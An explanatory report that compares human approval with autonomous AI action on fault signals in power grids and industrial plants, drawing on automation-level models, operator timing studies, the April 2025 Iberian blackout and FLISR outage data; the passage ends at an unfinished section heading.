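# Human approval or autonomous AI action on fault signals in power grids and industrial plants

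## How are grids and plants controlled, and what would it mean to give an AI authority?

A power grid carries electricity from generating stations over high-voltage transmission lines to substations, then over lower-voltage distribution lines, or feeders, to homes and businesses. Automatic equipment and human operators run the grid together, as they do nuclear reactors and chemical plants. Some failures trigger an automatic response within a fraction of a second. Others raise an alarm in a control room, where an operator has to work out what has happened and what to do. Engineers are now also considering AI controllers, which use machine learning or a language model to diagnose the state of the grid or plant and either propose control commands or issue them directly.

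Any such controller starts from a fault signal, a measurement or alarm indicating that equipment has failed or left its safe range. Fault signals can be false, so an AI that acts on one immediately may disconnect working equipment. But if a person checks the signal first, the damage may happen before they finish. The harm in either case depends a good deal on which part of the control system the AI runs.

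### Three control loops

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) draws three nested loops for nuclear plants. Bye works at Norway's Halden project, which studies people and technology in nuclear plants. He uses "control loop" to mean all the functions that directly influence a plant's state in real time, including the operators.

The innermost loop is regulatory control. In a tank that must stay half full, for example, a sensor measures the level, and a controller compares it with the target and opens or closes a valve slightly. The classic PID controller adds three terms, proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. Bye mentions a tank in the chemical industry where a PID controller was inadequate but a machine-learning agent, once trained, held the level perfectly. Before a nuclear plant installed such an agent, the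 main question would be whether engineers could confine it. If the agent has a few known inputs and one known output, they can test it for exactly the job it will do.

The safety loop sits around this and shuts the plant down when something goes wrong. Its designers have traditionally relied on diversity (different kinds of equipment doing the same job, so that one flaw cannot disable all of it), analogue backups and formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in this loop, and Bye does not think the field is ready for AI. Drawing on a proposal by R. Winther, Bye describes one possible way to introduce it, in which an AI would run alongside a conventional safety system and the safety claim would rest entirely on the conventional system.

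The outermost loop runs through the control room and has the most points where an AI could be added. The AI could filter alarms before the operators see them, suggest a diagnosis, or work through a written procedure. In Bye's diagram, one AI box bypasses the control room and acts on the plant directly, though operators can interrupt it.

Bye also identifies uses outside the loops, such as planning maintenance or searching old incident reports. The users there are engineers with time to think, so a wrong answer does less immediate harm. But the separation is incomplete, because bad maintenance can leave a hidden weakness that shows up months later, and a language model that searches incident reports becomes part of the control loop once someone connects it to live advice for operators.

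Nuclear regulators define risk with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? These questions show why the position matters so much. For the tank controller, confinement and testing address the first two, and the safety loop limits the consequences if the controller fails. An AI with authority over all the switches and valves run from a control room is much harder to confine, and it may issue a wrong command that no safety system was built to catch.

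Bye wrote about reactors, so the scheme needs some adjusting for a grid. Automatic generation control, a program that adjusts power stations to hold the grid's frequency steady, provides regulatory control. Protection relays, which open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when their measurements match a fixed rule, roughly correspond to the safety loop. A grid also has a control room. But a grid can't retreat to a safe state by shutting down, as a reactor usually can. Opening a breaker protects the line but cuts off whoever was depending on it, so a needless protective action can cause the outage that the operators are there to prevent.

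### The control room and its alarms

A grid control room has three to five dispatchers per shift, according to Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) in *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, slides from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Shifts typically last 12 hours and rotate between days and nights. The dispatchers keep the power on, prevent it from hurting anyone, and protect the equipment.

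Most of what operators know about the grid comes through software. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) list the main tools in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a study by the same laboratory for the US Department of Energy. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) lets an operator monitor and switch distant equipment. A state estimator calculates the load and generation at every location, and fills in for failed meters. Contingency analysis calculates what would happen if another piece of equipment went out of service. When a problem occurs, operators have three basic options: change how much power generators produce, how the network is connected, or how much power customers draw. Cassiadoro and colleagues think operators underuse the second option because their usual tools do not identify which reconnections would help.

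Engineers still choose among these moves largely by hand. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including staff of the transmission operators RTE and TenneT, reports that grid engineers think up a remedy, try it in a simulator, and use experience to decide what to try next, with few automated assistants. Each decision also has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect.

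A fault signal in such a room may be a relay's report that it has tripped, a line sensor's reading of a surge in current, or an outage flag from a customer's smart meter, which some utilities use, according to the trade magazine T&D World. It may also be a warning from contingency analysis, which comes from a model rather than a measurement taken at the moment of the supposed failure. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that errors in the model can produce false alarms or, worse, hide a problem that needs correcting.

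Andersen and colleagues distinguish false alarms, where the event never happened, from nuisance alarms, which are technically true but unnecessary or keep sounding after someone has fixed the problem. They also describe cascading alarms, in which one event leads to another and each triggers its own alarm. A major disturbance can generate hundreds or even thousands of alarms, and even if all of them are true, the operator may not find the one that matters.

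### One short circuit, from sensor to restoration

Suppose a branch falls across a feeder that has three sections. Section 1 starts at the substation, the branch lands on section 2, and section 3 lies beyond section 2. A normally open tie switch at the far end of section 3 could connect it to a neighbouring feeder.

A relay at the substation detects that the current through the branch exceeds a set limit and trips the breaker. Many utilities also use reclosers, which are breakers that close again after a short pause in case the branch has dropped clear. If the fault is still there after a few attempts, the recloser locks open, leaving all three sections without power before any person or AI has made a decision.

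Without further automation, the next step is a customer's phone call. *Integrating a Fault Location, Isolation and Restoration System*, from NEMA, the American association of electrical manufacturers, says the utility then sends a crew to look for the damage. SCADA may give a rough location, but it doesn't show which fuse blew or how far the fault is from the locked recloser. Finding the fault and restoring power can take from 20 minutes to several hours. Where crews search by hand, the search accounts for about 20 to 30 per cent of an outage's length, according to T&D World.

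Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) does much of this by remote switching. It combines fault indicators and smart reclosers on the lines with a management system at the utility, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Monitoring and Control Technologies* (2024). The department's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) describes the sequence. Line sensors show that fault current passed through section 1 and into section 2 but went no further, so the fault must be in section 2. The software opens the switch between sections 1 and 2, then the one between sections 2 and 3, which isolates the damaged section. Closing the tie switch supplies section 3 from the neighbouring feeder, and closing the substation breaker restores power to section 1. Only the customers on section 2 have to wait for the repair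 crew, who now know where to go. Apostolov writes in *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems* that outages often shrink from hours to seconds.

In the same scenario, a defective sensor at the start of section 3 could register a fault current that never passed it. The software would then locate the fault in section 3, isolate that healthy section, and send power back into section 2, where the branch is still lying on the line. The relay would trip again, but the damaged line would be live for a moment and could injure someone if it had come down in a garden.

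Utilities already have to decide whether a person should check for mistakes before FLISR acts, because they can set it to switch by itself or to wait for an operator's validation. Of the companies in the 2014 report, CenterPoint Energy in Houston required validation, Duke Energy ran its system fully automatically, and NSTAR in Massachusetts moved to full automation during the project. FLISR of this kind can follow programmed switching logic without any machine learning, but utilities would face the same choice about the operator's role with an AI controller.

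### Two ways to be wrong

| | There is a real fault | There is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Action follows** | Correct action, if it is on the right equipment and in time | False action |
| **No action follows** | Missed fault | Correct restraint |

A missed fault is a real fault that no correct action addresses in time. A false action is a control action taken when there is no fault, or on the wrong equipment. The two can happen together, as with the defective sensor, when the software takes a false action on section 3 and misses the fault in section 2.

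The definition also includes time. An operator who reaches the right diagnosis ten minutes after a transformer has burnt out has missed the fault. Comparisons of people with machines can easily overlook this if they count only right and wrong answers.

Setting the threshold for action involves a tradeoff between missed faults and false actions. Requiring less evidence before opening a switch reduces missed faults but increases false actions, and requiring more evidence does the reverse. Better sensors or better diagnosis can reduce both.

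### Four ways to divide the decision

Most of this field still uses the vocabulary of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation depends on how many of these stages a machine performs and how completely it performs each one.

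A ten-point scale describes how much control a computer has over the choice of action. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Four arrangements on this scale cover most of the ways a grid or plant could use an AI controller.

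| Arrangement | After a fault signal | If the person does not respond | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operation | A person diagnoses the fault and acts without an AI | No action | 1 |
| Human approval | The AI proposes an action and waits until a person accepts it | No action | 5 |
| Human veto | The AI acts unless a person stops or reverses it | The action goes ahead | 6, or 7 if the person can only reverse it |
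| AI operation | The AI acts, and nobody expects a person to intervene in time | The action goes ahead | 7 to 10 |

The third column matters most because it separates approval from veto. A distracted operator causes missed faults under approval and lets false actions through under veto. Product descriptions tend to treat the two alike, since both put a person "in the loop".

The line between human approval and AI operation is not always clear. A level 4 system, where the AI recommends a switching plan and the operator carries it out by hand, counts as human approval because nothing happens until somebody accepts the plan. A system that acts unless the operator vetoes it within two seconds is, in practice, AI operation. The right to reverse an AI's action helps only to the extent that the action can be reversed. A dispatcher can quickly close a feeder switch again, but a reactor that has shut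 down needlessly takes much longer to bring back.

The name of an arrangement also doesn't settle how much the machine does at the earlier stages. Two control rooms might both work by human approval. In one, the dispatcher sees the raw current readings next to the AI's proposal. In the other, the AI has already filtered the alarms and summarised the diagnosis, so the dispatcher approves a conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it. Both dispatchers have the same formal authority, but only the first could notice the defective sensor. Parasuraman and colleagues insisted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and in the second room the dispatcher's job has changed from diagnosing faults to reviewing the AI's diagnosis.

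Grid operators' accounts of machine learning are mostly cautious. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, presents it in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations in real time. The grid assistant that Mussi and colleagues outline would also recommend actions to operators. For air traffic control, they describe a range from "management by consent", in which the AI acts with human approval, to full automation, in which people can only revise the AI's decisions afterwards.

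In *Envisioning 21st Century Mixed-Initiative Operations for Energy Systems*, Lew, Boring and Ulrich (2022) see AI as probably the only option for switching decisions that fall within microseconds to seconds. They think human approval would be a pretence in these cases, because a person at a screen would complacently agree when prompted while everyone hoped the delay was not too long. They are surely right that approval cannot work in microseconds, but an AI does not have to take over, because relays with fixed rules already handle the fastest cases. Their argument is stronger for decisions that take seconds and are too complicated for a simple rule.

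Lew and colleagues would also match oversight to the stakes. A home battery can charge and discharge on its own under a few safety rules, while a gigawatt-scale power station needs constant human vigilance. They want people to be able to take manual control when one program coordinates thousands of home batteries, because a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call the complacency of a person at the screen automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own check of the evidence. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on research into cockpit aids, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias can cause. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite contradictory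 information.

On the feeder, a dispatcher who overlooks a sagging voltage because no alarm has sounded makes an omission error and misses a fault. A dispatcher who approves the plan to isolate section 3, even though a customer has already phoned to report a branch on the line in section 2, makes a commission error that results in a false action. A commission error can also lead to a missed fault, for example if the AI labels a real alarm as false and the dispatcher stands down despite evidence to the contrary.

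Automation bias can also affect operators who work without an AI, because alarm programs are themselves automated aids and a silent one can mislead them. These operators are therefore not a bias-free baseline. The term has a second meaning in the grid literature, where Andersen and colleagues use it for an algorithm's own tendency to take a particular action when nothing warrants it.

### Relay, learned controller, language-model agent

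"AI" has meant several things in this industry. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from the US national laboratory NLR, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades. It counts as AI the expert systems that imitate a human specialist through if-then rules. Machine learning, deep learning and the large foundation models behind today's chatbots came later. A statement that AI has a long record on the grid may therefore be true without applying to language models.

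A protection relay applies a rule that an engineer wrote. If the current stays above a set value for a set time, the breaker opens. The engineer can calculate the settings, inject a test current and see whether the relay trips when it should. Relays sometimes go wrong because of bad settings, faulty instruments or a situation the engineer did not foresee, but afterwards somebody can read the rule and find out why.

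A learned controller has no such rule to read. Engineers train it on recorded or simulated data, which produces a large numerical function that takes in measurements and outputs, say, a valve position. Bye thinks that engineers can to some extent validate that such a system gives the same output for the same input, and can therefore treat it much like other deterministic software. This validation is useful but limited, because a controller can give the same wrong answer every time to a plant state that was missing from its training data. The confinement that Bye asks for is the stronger safeguard, since a controller that can move only one valve can do only so much damage.

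A language-model agent reads alarm messages, procedures and tool readings as text, then writes a diagnosis or switching plan, or calls other software to carry out a plan. Neither its inputs nor its outputs are limited to a fixed list. Bye's main worry is hallucination, in which a model makes confident but false statements. Bye writes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. Taken at face value, the first failure rate is 60,000 times the second. The comparison is loose, because Bye does not specify whether the nuclear figure applies per hour or per use, and the 94 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement of a particular model. Bye would still consider using language models to spot patterns in a flood of alarms, as a supplement to the operators' own analysis.

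These differences limit what any piece of evidence can support. The long service of relays doesn't justify trusting a learned controller, nor does a chatbot's invented diagnosis discredit a well-tested controller on a single tank. FLISR's record is evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of fast switching, but says little about whether a language model can judge an unfamiliar fault. Bye expects regulators to constrain the technologies differently, yet holds that a plant must achieve the same level of safety whichever technology it uses. These views are compatible because the technologies differ in how hard it is to prove that they meet that level. An engineer can test a relay's rule at its limits and a confined controller across its range of inputs, but there is no natural end to the list of cases to test for an agent that reads and writes free text.

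## How much time does a fault leave, and how much does a person need?

Human approval works only if the operator can respond before it is too late to prevent the damage. The time available runs from the first sign of a fault to the last moment when action can still prevent damage. The time required is how long an operator needs to notice the fault, diagnose it, decide and act. Physics and equipment design mostly determine the time available, while training, procedures and screens affect the time required.

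*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), puts the time available to an operator and the time required on one timeline. The plant alerts the operator at T1. The operator has diagnosed the problem and planned a response by Tp, and has carried it out by Tc. T3 is the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. The time available is therefore T3 − T1, the time required is Tc − T1, and the action succeeds only if Tc comes before T3.

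The same arithmetic applies to a grid. Suppose an alarm shows that a line is carrying too much current and will sag dangerously after 15 minutes. The dispatcher takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to work out which reconnection would help and 3 to arrange the switching, which leaves 5 minutes to spare. If a heavier overload cut the limit to 8 minutes, the dispatcher could make the same correct diagnosis and still finish 2 minutes too late. An AI controller could propose the reconnection within seconds, but the dispatcher would still need some of the 5 minutes allotted to diagnosis to check the proposal.

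### Grid events by timescale

Grid events range from a tenth of a second to most of a day. In the table below, the figures for Spain and Portugal are from the blackout of April 2025. The sources are Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation. The entries for relays, automatic generation control and overloaded lines are typical engineering values, which vary between grids.

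| Event | Timescale | What or who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a transmission line | About 0.1 second to trip, including the breaker | Protection relay |
| Cascade of generator trips | 834 MW lost within 0.65 second in Spain | Protection at each plant |
| Load shedding on low frequency | Three stages in under 3 seconds in Spain | Relays that disconnect pumps and customers |
| Ordinary imbalance between supply and demand | New instructions every few seconds, correction over several minutes | Automatic generation control |
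| Thermal overload of a line | Often 10 to 30 minutes, less if the overload is severe | Dispatcher, with relays as a backstop |
| Starting a gas-fired power station | 90 minutes for the fastest plant on offer in Spain | Dispatcher and plant staff |
| Restoration after an outage | 20 minutes to several hours for a feeder searched by hand, 12 to 16 hours for Portugal and Spain | Dispatchers and field crews |

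Load shedding shows why a person cannot make the decisions in the fast rows. A European grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency drops when demand exceeds generation. Spanish relays disconnect pumping stations at 49.5 and 49.3 hertz, then begin disconnecting other customers at 49.0. Each stage is supposed to stop the fall before the next is needed. By the time a dispatcher had read the first alarm, the frequency would have passed all three thresholds.

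An overloaded line leaves more time to respond because metal takes time to heat up. Grid companies therefore publish emergency ratings, which allow a line to carry extra current for a limited period. The dispatcher has that period to redirect the flow.

### The Iberian blackout: half an hour of warning

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. Engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were unaffected, led the investigation by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe driven by excessive voltage.

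Voltage on a transmission grid depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. Generators absorb it too, so when a generator disconnects, the voltage around it tends to rise.

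The trouble started at 12:03, when voltage and power across the peninsula began to swing about 0.6 times a second. The swings lasted nearly five minutes, and Red Eléctrica thinks they probably came from a fault in the controls of one solar plant in Badajoz province. A slower oscillation affected the wider European grid from 12:19 to 12:22.

The operators had a protocol for the oscillations and enough time to follow it. They reconnected transmission lines, cut exports to France and put the direct-current link to France into a steadier mode. The oscillations died down, but these measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. The operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled voltages low. They now needed those reactors again, and started reconnecting them at 12:22.

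The operators also looked for more generators that could control voltage. The fastest gas plant available needed an hour and a half, and Red Eléctrica scheduled it to reach its minimum output at 14:00. The other measure under way was a cut in exports to Portugal, though accounts of its timing differ. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the Portuguese operator agreed to start at 12:45 at the earliest, while Red Eléctrica writes that the adjustment began at 12:27. At 12:30 the voltage was rising but still within Spain's legal limits.

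### The last 84 seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
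| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link trips and the system collapses |

Spanish rules at the time tied a renewable plant's reactive power to its output. When the plants generated less during the first minute, they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. The higher voltage tripped generators, which left even less reactive power being absorbed and tripped others. The first trip came 27 seconds before the collapse, and the second came 19 seconds later. The operators then had about three seconds before the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

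An operator who spotted the rise at 12:32:00 would have had 57 seconds before the first trip. Pressing a button takes less time than that, but ENTSO-E's panel concluded that operators did not have time to decide which reactor to connect and then carry out the switching. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and the rest was available but remained unused.

Even Europe's system for classifying grid incidents is set up for slower faults. It records a high-voltage violation only after 30 seconds, according to a section of the panel's final report reproduced by a Spanish-language blog (2026). Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds, so under this rule the country had no such violation that day, although high voltage caused the blackout.

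Automatic systems took most of the actions in those 84 seconds, and many of those actions were bad. Red Eléctrica argues that the Granada transformer should not have tripped, since the voltage at its connection to the transmission grid was within limits. Power Magazine reports that the panel found protection at some plants set to trip below the required voltage, and some that tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. If these accounts are right, the trips were false actions, taken in milliseconds, and each made the next more likely. Load shedding worked as designed but also did harm, because disconnecting customers raises the voltage.

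The panel recommended that grid operators automate their shunt reactors. A fixed rule like a protection relay's would be enough for this, without machine learning. The panel also wanted operators to act earlier. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) explains that an alert that the grid is weakened could prompt them to act before the next incident.

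Sources disagree on whether anyone could have foreseen the Iberian incident. Red Eléctrica maintains that at 12:00 there were no signs even remotely suggesting what followed. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States, points to overvoltage at around 10:30 that had already disconnected some customers, and notes that the operators did not start running the grid more cautiously. Both organizations have interests at stake. Red Eléctrica ran the control room, and EPRI was under contract to Iberdrola and Endesa for its review, and those companies' power plants are also part of the dispute.

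EPRI reports that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link twice. The software that checks whether the grid could survive another failure typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, so after a burst of switching its results are out of date until the next run. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish operators had or what these tools showed them, but a dispatcher who approves an AI's proposals faster than the software updates would be relying on outdated results.

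### The time-reliability curve

The best-developed estimates of how long people need come from nuclear plants. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980; final edition 1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, sets out THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method for estimating how often operators make mistakes. The handbook includes a time-reliability curve, which gives the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time.

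| Minutes since the signal | Estimated chance of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 30 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 | 30 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes the chance of failure falls tenfold every ten minutes. With t in minutes, the curve there is

P(t) = 10^(−t/10)

which gives about 3 per cent at 15 minutes. The last column shows how little confidence the numbers deserve. A factor of 10 means that the true value might be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate for 20 minutes covers anything from one failure in a thousand to one in ten. If a second abnormal event arrives at nearly the same time, Swain and Guttmann add ten minutes for diagnosing it, and another ten for a third. Major grid disturbances tend to produce several events at once.

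The curve covers only diagnosis, so an analyst has to add the time for carrying out the action. It also describes a crew working without an AI. A good AI proposal should save time, but how much depends on how the crew uses it. Accepting the proposal unread takes a few seconds, while checking it against the raw measurements means repeating a good part of the diagnosis, so the curve is a better guide to the time needed when someone checks.

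In March 1993, a steam generator tube burst at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. According to a preliminary analysis by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the operators shut down the reactor but took an hour longer than they should have to diagnose the leak. One radiation monitor was defective, and two others had alarm thresholds set too high. The automatic safety system had also isolated the monitors on the affected pipework when it started. The crew added to the delay by using procedures poorly, and they isolated the damaged steam generator three hours after the rupture.

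According to the handbook's figures, a crew would fail to diagnose an event within an hour about once in 10,000 times. The slow diagnosis at Palo Verde is a single case and can't refute that estimate. But the estimate applies to events that are clearly signalled in the control room, and the Palo Verde event was not. A human check is most valuable, and takes longest, when the fault signals are wrong, as they were there.

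### How old are these numbers?

The curve is more than forty years old and rests largely on expert judgement. It was intended for control rooms with panels of dials and switches, well before computer screens replaced them. Later in the 1980s, other analysts thought the existing models relied too heavily on opinion, so they built curves from simulator exercises, grouping similar tasks together.

*Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events* (2024) still treats diagnosis as one of the hardest tasks for a nuclear control-room crew, because a plant's behaviour changes rapidly just after something goes wrong. Simulator studies have added evidence on particular tasks, but no newer curve has generally replaced the one from 1983. The figures are only a rough guide. One minute is far too short for a crew to diagnose a fault, ten minutes may not be enough, and thirty usually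 is.

There is much less evidence from grid control rooms. *To Err is Human* (Burnham, 2016) reports preliminary observations from a Sandia pilot study with operators from Green Mountain Power, a Vermont utility. The operators restored power in five simulated outages, with and without automation, while researchers timed each action. The most expert operator was the slowest. Others were "racing the clock", making decisions on screen before they had dealt with the field crew, and some opened and closed switches to see what would happen. The study was small, and operators may be more careful in a real outage, but it suggests that a short response time can result from skipping checks.

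Rare events make this worse. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform one in their career, yet must stay competent at them. Average response times for routine switching are a poor guide to how quickly operators handle these tasks.

### When do engineers count on a person?

Safety engineers use minimum times to decide whether a design may depend on an operator. The US nuclear standard for this, ANSI/ANS-58.8, was first issued in 1984. Its early editions helped designers decide whether an operator could start a safety function or an automatic system had to. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a paper by General Electric engineers, describes the 1984 timings as simple rules for preliminary design, with deliberately conservative margins.

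A plant's safety analysis may credit a manual action only if the design leaves at least the minimum time. This minimum is for planning, and an earlier edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard warned against using it to estimate how fast operators really act. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), sets out methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time each action needs. This is a sensible change, because a plant can then test its own crews on its own equipment.

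Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a nuclear plant's safety systems to need no help from operators for about 30 minutes after the control room learns of the problem. Western European regulators have the same rule for reactors but start counting at the initiating event. For work outside the control room, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes.

ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute rule is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is meant to make designers build automatic systems that can cope alone in the early stages, when people are most likely to make mistakes. During that period operators may start a safety system, but they must not be able to stop one that is responding correctly. ONR allows exceptions, such as for a crane driver who is already at the controls, hears an unmistakable alarm and only ever has to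 stop the crane.

Chemical plants use a shorter limit. In layer of protection analysis, engineers list the independent safeguards between an initial failure and an accident, then multiply their chances of failing. An alarm counts as a safeguard only if the operator has enough time to respond. Company rules differ, but ten minutes is a common minimum for an action from the control room. Engineers usually assume that the response fails one time in ten, which happens to match Swain and Guttmann's estimate for ten minutes.

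Suppose the cooling of a chemical reactor fails once in ten years. If an alarm leaves the operator 15 minutes to respond, engineers can estimate that the failure will get past this layer of protection once in a hundred years. If the reactor overheats in four minutes, they can't count the alarm as protection, however skilled the operator is, and the estimate stays at once in ten years. The plant then needs an automatic shutdown or a design that heats up more slowly. The alarm must also be independent of whatever failed, so a high-temperature alarm doesn't count if it reads the sensor whose failure stopped the cooling.

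Operators in both industries need more than time. For actions within the first 30 minutes, ONR wants alarms that operators cannot miss or misread, simple instructions, regular practice and clear feedback that the action has worked. Many grid alarms would fail the first condition during a major disturbance, when hundreds arrive.

### Where human approval is physically possible

Nobody can usefully approve a relay trip, load shedding as frequency collapses, or the response to a voltage cascade like Spain's once generators have started to disconnect. In these cases, the practical choice is between automatic systems, most of which can follow fixed rules.

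When a fault leaves roughly one to ten minutes, a person has time to press "accept" but often not to check whether the AI is right. Approval may still work for one familiar action with an unambiguous signal, as with the crane. Approval would be mostly a formality for a disturbance with several possible causes.

Human approval becomes a real option when a fault leaves ten to thirty minutes, provided that the AI shows its evidence and the switching itself is quick. Many line overloads and process alarms fall into this range. A nuclear regulator would generally still refuse to rely on the operator. Beyond half an hour, time is rarely the obstacle. Starting power stations, planning a restoration and rearranging the grid before a forecast problem all leave time for a person to check. FLISR can also wait for an operator if customers on healthy sections can tolerate a longer outage.

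A single incident can move through several of these ranges. In July 2021 the Iberian grid separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) records no major damage to the system, and operators had time to reconnect it. In April 2025 the longer period came first. From 12:22 the operators had ten minutes to consider and approve a proposal to connect more reactors, if any person or program had seen the need for it, but by 12:33:16 they had three seconds.

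## What has fast automatic action gained and cost on real grids?

Utilities run FLISR both with and without operator approval, so its record is the closest we have to a field comparison of human approval and autonomous action. Evidence of the harm fast action can do comes mostly from transmission relays, solar inverters and the backup supplies of data centres. All of these systems follow fixed rules written by engineers, so an AI controller that learned its behaviour from data could do better or worse.

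### What does an operator's approval cost?

The U.S. Department of Energy gathered figures on 266 FLISR operations in five projects between April 2013 and March 2014. It used two standard measures: the number of customers who lost power for five minutes or longer ("customers interrupted") and the total time they spent without it ("customer minutes"). The utilities estimated what both would have been without FLISR.

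| | Operator approves the switching | Fully automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to switch | Five minutes or more | Under one minute |
| Customers interrupted, estimate without FLISR | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer minutes, estimate without FLISR | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer minutes, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
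| Reduction | 47% | 53% |

Automatic switching did better on both measures, by 20 percentage points on the first but only 6 on the second. The five-minute threshold probably accounts for much of the gap between those two figures.

Suppose a fault cuts off a feeder with 1,000 customers, 300 of them on the damaged section, and the repair takes 90 minutes. Without FLISR, all 1,000 wait 90 minutes, a total of 90,000 customer minutes. Automatic switching restores the other 700 within a minute, so they don't count as interrupted, and both the number of customers interrupted and the customer minutes fall by 70 per cent. If an operator approves the same plan after six minutes, all 1,000 still count as interrupted, but customer minutes fall by 65 per cent because the 700 lose only six minutes each. If the operator approves it after four minutes, the utility records the same result as with automatic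 switching.

Many US states tie a utility's financial incentives to indices built from these two measures, so a utility can have a good reason to keep an outage under five minutes even when its customers would barely notice the difference. For most households, the difference between one minute and six is a small nuisance, and it may not matter much to a chemical plant whose pumps stopped at the first dip in voltage.

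### How far can the comparison be trusted?

The utilities did not randomly assign feeders to operator approval or full automation. Operators at CenterPoint in Houston approved every plan, while Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company used full automation, so the two columns may largely compare Houston with other places. The utilities also chose their feeders differently. Pepco Holdings, for example, started with its worst-performing ones.

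The department's figures show that the outages in the two groups differed even before FLISR had any effect. Dividing customer minutes by customers gives an expected outage of about 65 minutes per customer in the approval group and 89 in the automatic group.

The type of outage is a more serious problem for the comparison, because some faults cut off a whole feeder and others only part of it. The department found that FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by 55 per cent in partial outages and 37 per cent in full ones, almost the same gap as between automatic and approved switching. It did not publish results broken down by both outage type and switching method. If nearly all the partial outages had happened at the automated utilities, the type of outage alone would have produced reductions of about 53 per cent for automatic switching and 37 per cent for approved switching. That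 is an extreme case and probably not what happened, but the published data can't rule it out.

The totals are also inconsistent. According to the department's summary, FLISR spared about 270,000 customers an interruption and saved 38 million customer minutes, but the table above gives about 208,000 and 18 million. The 38 million figure is even higher than the 35.8 million minutes that the same utilities expected to lose without FLISR. The smaller figures are safer to use because they match the percentages.

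Automatic switching almost certainly restores power sooner, because it skips a step that takes minutes. A trial on comparable feeders would be needed to measure how much sooner, and how much of that gain is lost when an operator must approve the switching.

### NSTAR's three modes

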